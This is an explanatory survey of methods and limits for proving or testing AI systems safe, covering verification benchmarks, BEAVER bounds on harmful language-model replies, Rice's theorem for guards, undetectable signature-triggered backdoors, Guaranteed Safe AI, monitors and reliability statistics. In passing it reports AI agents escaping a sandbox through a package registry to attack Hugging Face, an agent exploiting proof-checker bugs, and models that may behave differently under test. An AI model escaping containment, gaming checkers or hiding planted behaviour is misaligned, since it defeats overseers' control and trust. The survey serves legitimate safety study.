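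The 2026 count of wrong results ran from 1 each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. This count mixes false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which matter much less to a certifier. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they rely on another tool finding a valid counterexample to detect a false proof, and an error that every tool shares would go unnoticed. To catch such errors, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that standard searches have trouble finding. Ladner and colleagues also want tools eventually to write out their proofs, so that a separate, much simpler program can check each step.

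Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after every operation, and different chips can round differently. A proof may therefore not hold on the machine that runs the network. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a specification on one machine but not on another. A certificate based on a proof should specify the hardware and software that will run the network, as well as the weights.

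### Randomized smoothing

Some networks are too large for bound propagation but still quick to run. For these, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a guarantee that does not depend on the network's size or design. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and reports the most common answer.

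Suppose the most common answer has probability p under this noise. Moving the original input a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but most of the old cloud and the new one still overlap, so p can fall only so far. After a move of length d, the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer stays the most common one while this probability is above one half, which holds for every move shorter than

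R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. No attack that moves the input by less than R can change the answer.

The operator has to estimate p by sampling. If 688 noisy copies all receive the same answer, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. More samples increase the radius slowly, and even 100,000 unanimous copies would raise it only to about 1.9. Because p is estimated from samples, the guarantee is statistical, although it covers every attack within the radius. It applies to the vote among noisy copies, not to the original classifier, and it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

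A radius of 1.16 also covers only small changes to a photograph. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the radius. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the radius covers a change of less than one brightness level out of 255 in each value. Operators can choose a larger σ, but more noise makes the photographs harder to classify. Researchers have applied similar methods to language models by perturbing the words of a prompt or their numerical representations.

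### Proofs about what a language model will write

A language model normally generates text by randomly sampling one token at a time from probabilities it computes. A prompt therefore has many possible replies, and the natural quantity to bound is the total probability of the replies that pass some check. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes proven upper and lower bounds on this probability for one prompt at a time.

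BEAVER explores the tree of possible replies instead of analysing the weights layer by layer. It always continues from the most probable unfinished reply. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model starts its reply to some prompt with "No" with probability 0.7, "Yes" with probability 0.2 and something else with probability 0.1. Before BEAVER explores any of these branches, the probability of passing is known only to lie between 0 and 1.

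1. The program runs the model on the prompt followed by "No". The model stops there with probability 0.9, so the complete reply "No" has probability 0.63. It passes the check, which raises the lower limit to 0.63.
2. The program runs the model on the prompt followed by "Yes". The model stops there with probability 0.6, so the complete reply "Yes" has probability 0.12. It fails the check, which lowers the upper limit to 0.88.
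3. The remaining replies have a total probability of 0.25 and could go either way. The probability of passing therefore lies between 0.63 and 0.88, even though the program has examined only two complete replies.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the reply passes with a probability of at least 90%, and risky otherwise. The prompt in this example is risky, because even the upper limit is below 90%.

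The BEAVER tests covered five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with between 4 billion and 70 billion weights each. Each of the three tasks had 300 prompts, which combined an ordinary test request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. In the first task, a reply failed if it contained any of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. In the second, it failed if a pattern-matching program flagged the code as insecure, and in the third, if a classifier called Detoxify rated the text as toxic. Replies were limited to 16 tokens in the email task and 32 in the others. The table gives the number of prompts that BEAVER proved safe, proved risky or left undecided.

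| Model | Insecure code: safe / risky / undecided | Toxicity: safe / risky / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 103 / 143 | 142 / 54 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59 / 117 / 124 | 1 / 281 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 / 120 / 161 | 0 / 262 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 / 97 / 146 | 74 / 93 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25 / 155 / 120 | 1 / 279 / 20 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks. On toxicity, it proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that sampled replies and added up their probabilities, and it ran the models less than a quarter as often. Few researchers had thought such proofs feasible for models of a useful size. The proofs are better at exposing bad behaviour than at ruling it out, though, because a "safe" prompt may still produce a failing reply one time in ten.

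Longer replies are much harder to analyse. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a particular reply of 32 tokens has a probability of about 3%. A reply of 300 tokens has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, so the program would have to examine an enormous number of replies to account for much of the total probability. If it examined fewer, its limits would still be correct but would stay close to 0 and 1.

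This problem is worse for models that reason in writing before they answer, because the reasoning is itself long. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains of reasoning from two such models and computed limits only for the answer that followed each chain. When the code drafted in a chain passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, a risk that someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

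Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also search the tree of replies, but look for rare failures. They test Phi-4 and two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, on individual prompts that mostly ask for help with dangerous or illegal acts. Their program compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless example replies, and uses the difference to choose which branches to explore first. It then adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. This total is a correct lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply, even if the program chooses branches poorly and misses some harmful replies.

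For one prompt to the smaller Llama model, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, which showed only that their probability was below 5.2%, with 95% confidence. The guided search proved that it was at least 1 in 2.4 million under the same settings. An attacker who sent this prompt 1.7 million times would have at least an even chance of getting a harmful reply. For a prompt to Phi-4, the proved minimum was only about 2 in 100 trillion. The true probability could be far higher in both cases because the method does not prove an upper limit, so it can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but never that it is safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own version of the method on their prompts, it proved fewer of them risky than BEAVER did.

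An attacker's choice of prompt matters more than chance, but both methods fix the prompt in advance. Wadhwa and colleagues partly address this by drawing prompts at random from a large collection of adversarial ones. With 95% confidence, each of the five models was risky on at least 42% of the email-address prompts in that collection. This is again an average over a known source, so it does not cover new prompts that an attacker might write.

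### Sets that nobody can write down

A proof requires a mathematical description of the inputs it covers and the outputs it allows. For ACAS Xu, both descriptions are short lists of numbers. For a network that brakes for pedestrians, the allowed output is easy to describe, but the input set should contain every image that shows a pedestrian. Nobody can describe that set in terms of pixels, which is why engineers train a network for the task.

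One substitute is a small region around each photograph of a known pedestrian, as in the local robustness benchmarks. But when a pedestrian takes one step forward, thousands of pixels change by far more than 2 levels. The MetaRoom benchmark uses camera movement instead of pixel changes, which is closer to what a robot's camera would record, but its specifications cover only shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of around 0.00025 degrees.

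Another substitute is to have a second network generate the inputs. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator turns five numbers into an image of a road with a vehicle on it. One number sets the distance to the vehicle, and the other four control the surroundings. A tool can then prove something about every image the generator produces from a given range of those numbers. These images vary far more than those in a region around one photograph. But for the proof to apply to real roads, every real scene would also have to match an image the generator can produce, and only tests can support that assumption. The generator may be unable to produce a person in a carnival costume, just as the original classifier may be unable to recognise one.

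A similar difficulty arises with text. The safeNLP benchmark includes a small network that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. Its designers rephrased each question in several ways and used a language model to convert each version into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the results and asked for a proof that the network recognises every point in the box. A second network in the benchmark does the same for medical questions. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these checks, proving 433 and refuting 647. The 433 proofs do not cover every rewording, since a new one may fall outside the box, and some of the 647 counterexamples may be points that correspond to no sentence.

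It is difficult to specify which outputs are harmful. Nazeri and colleagues mostly use a short list of forbidden terms, so their check counts a refusal that mentions one of them as harmful and misses a dangerous answer that uses other words. A classifier such as Detoxify is more flexible, but then the proof is about Detoxify's ratings, including any mistakes. A language model can act as the judge if it runs without randomness, but the best error limit that Lamb and colleagues certified for such a judge was about one reply in six. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification" and that their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen check. They argue that ordinary benchmarks share this weakness because they use the same checks. This is a fair defence of BEAVER as a way of measuring models, but a certificate would still have to name the check and could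 not simply guarantee that answers are harmless.

Partial specifications can still be worth proving. The ten ACAS Xu properties do not fully define good collision avoidance, but checking them exposed 47 violations. The rule that the email assistant must not forward confidential messages to outside addresses is also partial, but it is precise, and the set of all messages of up to 10,000 characters is easy to define. Proving that the network follows this rule is hard because the network is large and there are so many possible messages, but better tools could make it easier. For claims about pedestrians, a faster tool would not help until somebody could say which images the proof should cover.

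Precise input sets are also useful while the system is running, because a few lines of code can check whether the five ACAS Xu inputs lie within the proved ranges and hand over to another system if they don't. A similar check for a car camera could compare each frame with the photographs around which a tool had proved robustness. But almost no frame from a real street would be within 2 levels of a stored photograph at every pixel, so the check would reject nearly all of them, including ordinary scenes such as a pedestrian on a crossing.

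## Whether a whole AI system can be proved safe

Customers usually buy a neural network as part of a larger system, in which a language model writes programs, operates tools and sends text to people who act on it. Computability theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can and cannot compute, limits what anyone can prove about such systems in general, but these limits are narrower than many accounts suggest.

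### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. A behavioural property, such as "never sends a confidential message", depends only on what a program does and not on how it is written, so "has fewer than 100 lines" is not one.

The proof builds on the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. A programmer could then write a program G that takes a program's code and uses the algorithm to check whether that program stops when given its own code. G runs forever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "runs forever". When G is given its own code, the algorithm's result is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists.

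Now suppose a firm has a checker that reads any program and decides whether it will ever send a confidential message. Take any program M and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run M until it stops, without letting it send anything.
2. Send a confidential message.

The new program breaks the rule exactly when M stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. The argument works for any other behavioural property if we replace step 2 with a behaviour that gets a different verdict from doing nothing.

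Rice's original theorem concerns the results programs return, but a program can do harm without returning a result. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore restates the theorem for the actions a program performs.

Both versions assume programs with unlimited time and memory. Rice's theorem does not apply to a single pass through a neural network, because the pass takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations and always stops. The theorem does apply to the programs a language model writes, and to a model that works in a loop with unlimited storage.

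### Guards, rulebooks and complexity

Amer and colleagues study guards, programs that read each output of a language model and pass or block it according to a policy. They assume that the model can produce every finite string. Under this assumption, a guard that never makes a mistake exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. An algorithm can check outputs against a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would delete a customer's files. Every guard for a policy that bans such code therefore misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks all of the forbidden code must also block infinitely many harmless programs.

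A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed mix of outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything harmless. This guard passes only the outputs on a very long list of harmless ones. They also prove that no guard can perfectly identify messages that lead the recipient to do harm. That proof assumes a recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they state that it is not a theorem about persuasion.

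Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, adds the requirement that a gatekeeper reading programs written by an AI assistant must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is that a program must never perform some forbidden action, the step at which the action happens is evidence of the violation. But no checkable kind of evidence covers every program that obeys the rule, because however many steps have been checked, the next could be a violation. If the rule is instead that a program must not let its published output depend on a secret, or that it must eventually answer every request, no checkable kind of evidence covers all the violations, and none covers all the compliant programs.

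Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given gatekeeper cannot approve. The program searches for evidence that would make the gatekeeper approve that same program, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the gatekeeper never approves an unsafe program, no such evidence exists, so the program searches forever and never performs the forbidden action.

Such cases rarely arise by chance. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe. Running programs for 8 steps missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running them for 128 steps missed none. However, an attacker who knows how long the test lasts can write a program that waits until it is over before doing anything unsafe.

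Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that applies even to single interactions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, no sound proof system can prove that a specific interaction both complies with the policy and has complexity above n. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first such statement and print the interaction, contradicting the proof that its complexity is above n.

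Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity, but this does not follow. The obstacle is proving how complex an interaction is, which a verifier doesn't need to do to certify compliance. For example, if the policy is that every reply must have an even number of characters, a program can check any reply by counting its characters, however complex the reply is.

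*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modifying systems and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a property that holds now will survive the next change. A developer can avoid this problem by having the system install only updates that come with a checked proof that they preserve the property, although the system will then refuse some safe updates. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as a sacrifice of generality, but for a certifier it is an ordinary condition, much like requiring a new certificate for each version.

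### Why particular systems can still have proofs

Rice's theorem rules out a method that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe. But a certifier usually has one system to assess, often from a developer who wants it to pass. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, point out that the lack of a universal method does not prevent a proof that a particular program is safe, just as mathematicians prove theorems without a method for deciding every mathematical statement.

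Such a proof usually depends on an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. For a conventional mail program, the invariant might be that the outgoing queue never contains a confidential message with an outside address. The queue starts empty, and the only instruction that adds messages to it runs only after the program checks the label and the address. If mail can leave only through the queue, the program will never send a confidential message outside, however long it runs and whatever messages it receives. Engineers have used this kind of reasoning to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

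A gatekeeper can also reject whatever it cannot prove safe. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, works this way, so it rejects some safe programs. Developers can tolerate this because they can rewrite a rejected program in a form the verifier accepts.

Even for one program, though, a proof may be hard to find. Pérez-Acle describes a program that opens a safe if it finds an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The program is a few lines long, but certifying that it will never open the safe requires a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists.

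### Why finite inputs do not help much

Real computers have finite memory, and language models accept inputs of limited length. Every question about how such a model responds is therefore decidable in principle, because a tester could try all the inputs. If a model has 50,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions, the number of full-length inputs is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4699

A computer that had tried 10^18 inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than 10^36 by now. If every atom in the observable universe were such a computer, together they would still have tried only about 10^116.

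Pérez-Acle proves that checking a program's code is not always much faster than running it. Suppose a gatekeeper must decide whether a program will perform a forbidden action within T steps, the most it may run. Someone can write a short program that runs the gatekeeper's procedure on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. If the procedure finishes within the T steps, its verdict is wrong, so a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes work for about as long as the program could run.

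A large number of inputs does not by itself make a proof impossible. Tools could verify the ACAS Xu networks over continuous ranges of inputs because they ruled out large regions at once. To do the same for a language model, a tool would need to find enough regularity in the model's billions of weights, and nobody knows whether enough exists.

### Planted behaviour that no efficient test detects

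Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can plant behaviour in a model and hide it from every efficient test, if unforgeable digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check. Most cryptographers believe that unforgeable signatures exist, though nobody has proved it.

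The altered model checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the trainer chose. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester who found an input that triggered the hidden behaviour would have forged a signature, which, under the assumption, nobody can do in a reasonable time. The trainer, who has the key, can turn almost any ordinary input into a trigger by changing it slightly.

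This argument covers testers who can only run the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for testers who can also read the weights, but only for some simple kinds of model and under stronger assumptions. A certifier who does not trust the trainer therefore cannot rely on clean test results, however many there are. The certificate would need evidence about the training, or a safeguard outside the model that works whatever triggers the behaviour.

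### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose designing AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that outsiders can audit. This evidence may be a full proof or a proved limit on the probability of harm. A weaker option is to estimate that limit with a method that becomes more reliable with more computation.

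Suppose an AI schedules a power station and the line out of the district can carry 100 megawatts. In the world model, local demand always lies between 30 and 50 megawatts, and the line carries the rest of the station's output. If the AI proposes to generate 120 megawatts, the line will carry between 70 and 90, so the verifier approves the plan without predicting demand exactly. It rejects a plan for 140 megawatts because the line might have to carry 110.

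Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot guarantee that an AI system is safe. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its protections within a day of release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

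### The objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson (*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*) and Hatfield-Dodds (*Formal Verification is Overrated*, 2024) doubt that this can work for the systems that matter most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to both.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, considers even a small language model far too large for verification tools. Results from the verification competitions support this view. But Guaranteed Safe AI does not require a proof about the weights, because the verifier can instead check each plan the AI proposes, as in the power station example.

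**The world model.** Dickson objects that the guarantees cover only a simplified model of the world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land safely. Hatfield-Dodds adds that the developer must then convince people that the world model is accurate, and might do better to study the threats directly. The reply is that a model can be imprecise and still be sound. A proof can rely on the statement "demand lies between 30 and 50 megawatts", for example, as long as demand stays in that range. For the same reason, the model can work with incomplete data about starting conditions, which was another of Dickson's concerns. If measurements depart from the model, a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system.

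This answer works well for power lines, where engineers know which quantities matter. It is weaker when an attacker can use a route that the model leaves out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They escaped through a package registry, a service that supplied software to the environment. Kang and Kim explain that the testers had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A proof based on the testers' model would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

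**The strength and duration of guarantees.** Dickson thinks rough estimates of failure rates would be a more reasonable aim than proofs of zero failures, and expects any guarantee to cover only short periods. The reply points out that a proof can also establish a limit on risk, such as "at most a 1% chance of overheating". Short guarantees can be enough if there is a reliable backup controller, because the verifier then only has to show, every few steps, that the backup could still bring the system to safety. This works for a power station that can reduce its output, but not for a system that might leak a confidential message, because the backup could not recall the message once it was sent.

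An AI might also hide something harmful in a plan that passes the check. The published defence is to require a proof that the plan is the only correct one, so that the AI can choose only whether to give the answer or withhold it. Few useful tasks have a single correct answer. For tasks with several, the proposal is to limit the AI's freedom to choose among acceptable plans.

Critics doubt that anyone can write a specification of safety for an open environment. The reply concedes that Guaranteed Safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It argues that the approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems, where engineers can list the states to avoid without defining everything people value.

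The sharpest disagreement is over a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products harmless. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply proposes a cautious test of whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter human cells, and admits that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Even if biologists could run the test, it would cover viral infection but not toxins, which can do harm without a virus.

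Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular version of the software, but somebody must still establish that the hardware has not been tampered with, a point accepted in the reply to Dickson.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI that writes verified software but doubts that such software can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI do not propose that it should. They present their approach as one part of a portfolio, with its earliest benefits in protecting critical infrastructure.

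### What became of the British programme

The British research agency ARIA has put these ideas into practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which began under Dalrymple's leadership. The original plan included a dedicated team to develop machine learning for the programme. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped this part because it expected ordinary progress in AI to provide many of the necessary abilities soon.

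Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, sets out its revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. Under its original 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields. ARIA has since moved the programme towards applications, with cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely starting points. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct. According to ARIA, the projects' targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

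This is a sensible place to begin, and it fits the critics' view of where proofs work. A model can match a program almost exactly, but not a supply chain or a human body.

### Checking each output with ordinary software

A narrower approach leaves the AI unverified and uses conventional code to check its output. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) recommends this when the rules are precise, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and mistakes have serious consequences. Its test case is Sudoku. To check a completed 9 × 9 grid, a program only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once, and that the original digits are unchanged.

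The neural network SATNet solved 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles that started with 31 to 42 digits, the range it was trained on. It solved only 3.2% of puzzles that started with 17 to 34 digits. AKOrN, the best purely neural solver in Kong and colleagues' comparison, solved 89.5% of these harder puzzles after generating 4,096 candidate answers for each. A checker stops every wrong grid from reaching the user, although it does not improve either network. When conditions shift, the system therefore refuses more often, but the answers it gives remain correct.

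In NeurASP, a neural network reads a puzzle's digits from images and a conventional program solves the puzzle. Every solution obeys the rules, but the program can only check it against the digits it receives. If the network reads a 7 as a 1, the program solves a different puzzle from the one in the images.

The same method can control actions. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can block every forbidden action and no permitted one under three conditions: the developers can list the forbidden actions, the monitor observes every action, and it can stop each one before it happens. The few lines of code that keep the email assistant from sending confidential messages outside are such a monitor, and they would stop even planted behaviour from breaking this rule. The second condition was not met in the incident at Hugging Face, where the agents used a route that no monitor covered.

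A monitor can also enforce its rule perfectly without achieving the rule's purpose. The assistant might read a price in a confidential contract and type it into a new message without a confidential label, which a filter that checks labels would let through. The firm could instead block all outside mail from any session in which the assistant has opened a confidential message. Conventional code can enforce this stricter rule, but the assistant could then no longer answer customers' questions about their own contracts.

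### What machine-written proofs change

Until recently, verified software was rare largely because proofs took so much expert labour. When the defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI wrote their reply, the best AI provers had just improved from 26% to 63% in a year on miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Progress since then has been much faster. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026.

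The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it with separate computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These checks did not require anyone to read 17 million lines or trust Claude. Certifiers could likewise let an AI they do not trust write a proof and check it with a much simpler program. The result also makes some programs certifiable for the first time. For example, if a program opens a safe only when it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, we can now prove that it will never open the safe,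 which nobody could have done before November.

The program that checks a proof can have errors that let it accept false proofs. Kang and Kim report that recent versions of Lean fixed several such errors, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to "prove" a contradiction in two different ways. An AI trained to get its proofs accepted may find such errors before people do, so a certifier should run important proofs through independently written checkers.

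Making proofs easier to produce should help most with conventional software, including the monitors and filters around a network. It may help less with the network's weights. Programmers write code for reasons that a proof can use, but the simplest explanation of why a large network behaves well may be nearly as complex as its billions of weights. In that case, there would be no short proof for even an excellent prover to find.

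They also don't settle what to prove. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence: every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. Mathematicians have long agreed on what every term in it means. Nobody has stated "this assistant does no harm" with comparable precision. Dickson expected AI to help with proving but thought modelling and specification would be harder, and events so far support that view.

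The defenders answer that AI can help people write specifications too, by suggesting wording and finding cases the current version gets wrong. Cheap proofs make this more practical, because a firm can revise a rule without paying experts for months of work. For example, an AI might find that the email rule allows the assistant to copy a confidential price into an unmarked message. The firm tightens the rule, and the AI then finds that the firm's outside lawyers can no longer receive contracts. A prover could quickly verify the filter against either version, but the firm has to decide whether its lawyers count as outsiders.

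## How much failure-free testing shows

When a network is too large to verify, or nobody can write the specification a proof would need, a developer can still run the system many times and count its failures. The best possible result is no failures, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

### The rule of three

Suppose the email assistant breaks its rule on a fraction p of messages, and a tester draws n messages at random from the firm's mail. The chance that the assistant handles all n correctly is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The tester wants to rule out any p so high that a clean record would have been unlikely. At 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the boundary is where

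e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 messages, the assistant has to handle 30,000 messages without failing. If it fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 messages for the same claim. The size of the network makes no difference, because the calculation uses only the test results.

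The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of cases as later use, and that the system stays the same. It also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false for a model that can recognise tests.

### One failure in a billion hours

The usual target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is not excessive. If a critical system only just meets the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years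 to log that many hours, and 1,000 aircraft would need about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion at about the same time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated how long testers would wait for a first failure if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is over a million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units.

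They also considered whether testers could save time by repairing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs. But the last faults would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

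Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. A flight controller processes ten or more inputs a second, so each hour of flight requires tens of thousands of tests. If a system received one input a day and a tester could check each in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take only 1.3 years. An email assistant is closer to this second case, and its developers can test many copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say the main doubt is now whether testers can trust the test equipment and the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. Three million simulated emails are poor evidence if they don't resemble the firm's mail, or if the judge that marks the replies mislabels one in six.

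### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and watches it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should put the chance of another 9,000 at 10%. To expect much more than this, the observer needs good reasons for confidence from before the test.

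One possible reason for confidence is the developer's past success. If a development method has produced ten highly reliable products in ten attempts, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next attempt an 11/12 chance of success. That leaves a one in twelve chance of failure, which is far more than one in a billion. Another possible reason is redundancy, in which separate teams write different versions of a program and the system compares their outputs. In experiments this improved reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because inputs that are hard for one team's program tend to be hard for the others too. Networks trained on similar data may well have the same problem.

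Combining a good development history with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the gain is modest, far short of the several orders of magnitude needed. They accept that software can be extremely reliable. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but their operators could know this only after running many of them for a long time. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini explain that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required, although other writers have often credited them with a universal limit.

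### Conservative Bayesian inference

Driverless cars are the best-documented test of these ideas on systems that contain neural networks. In 2013 human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^−8 is about 275 million. Strigini notes in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that a fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

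The calculation leaves out what engineers knew before the cars went on the road. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a full probability distribution over possible fatality rates. Engineers rarely have grounds for choosing one, and a distribution chosen for mathematical convenience may be more optimistic than the evidence justifies. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement such as "we are 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". The method then uses the distribution that is least favourable to the safety claim while still fitting that statement.

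Let θ be the prior confidence (here 0.9), ε the fatality rate the engineers aimed for (1.09 × 10^−10 per mile) and p the rate they want to rule out (1.09 × 10^−8). For a clean record, the least favourable distribution has only two possibilities. With probability θ the car only just meets the goal, and with probability 1 − θ its rate is just above p. A far more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test, so the hardest one to rule out is only slightly too dangerous. After n miles without a fatality, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

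θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

With θ = 0.9, the car needs 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With θ = 0.1, it needs 476 million.

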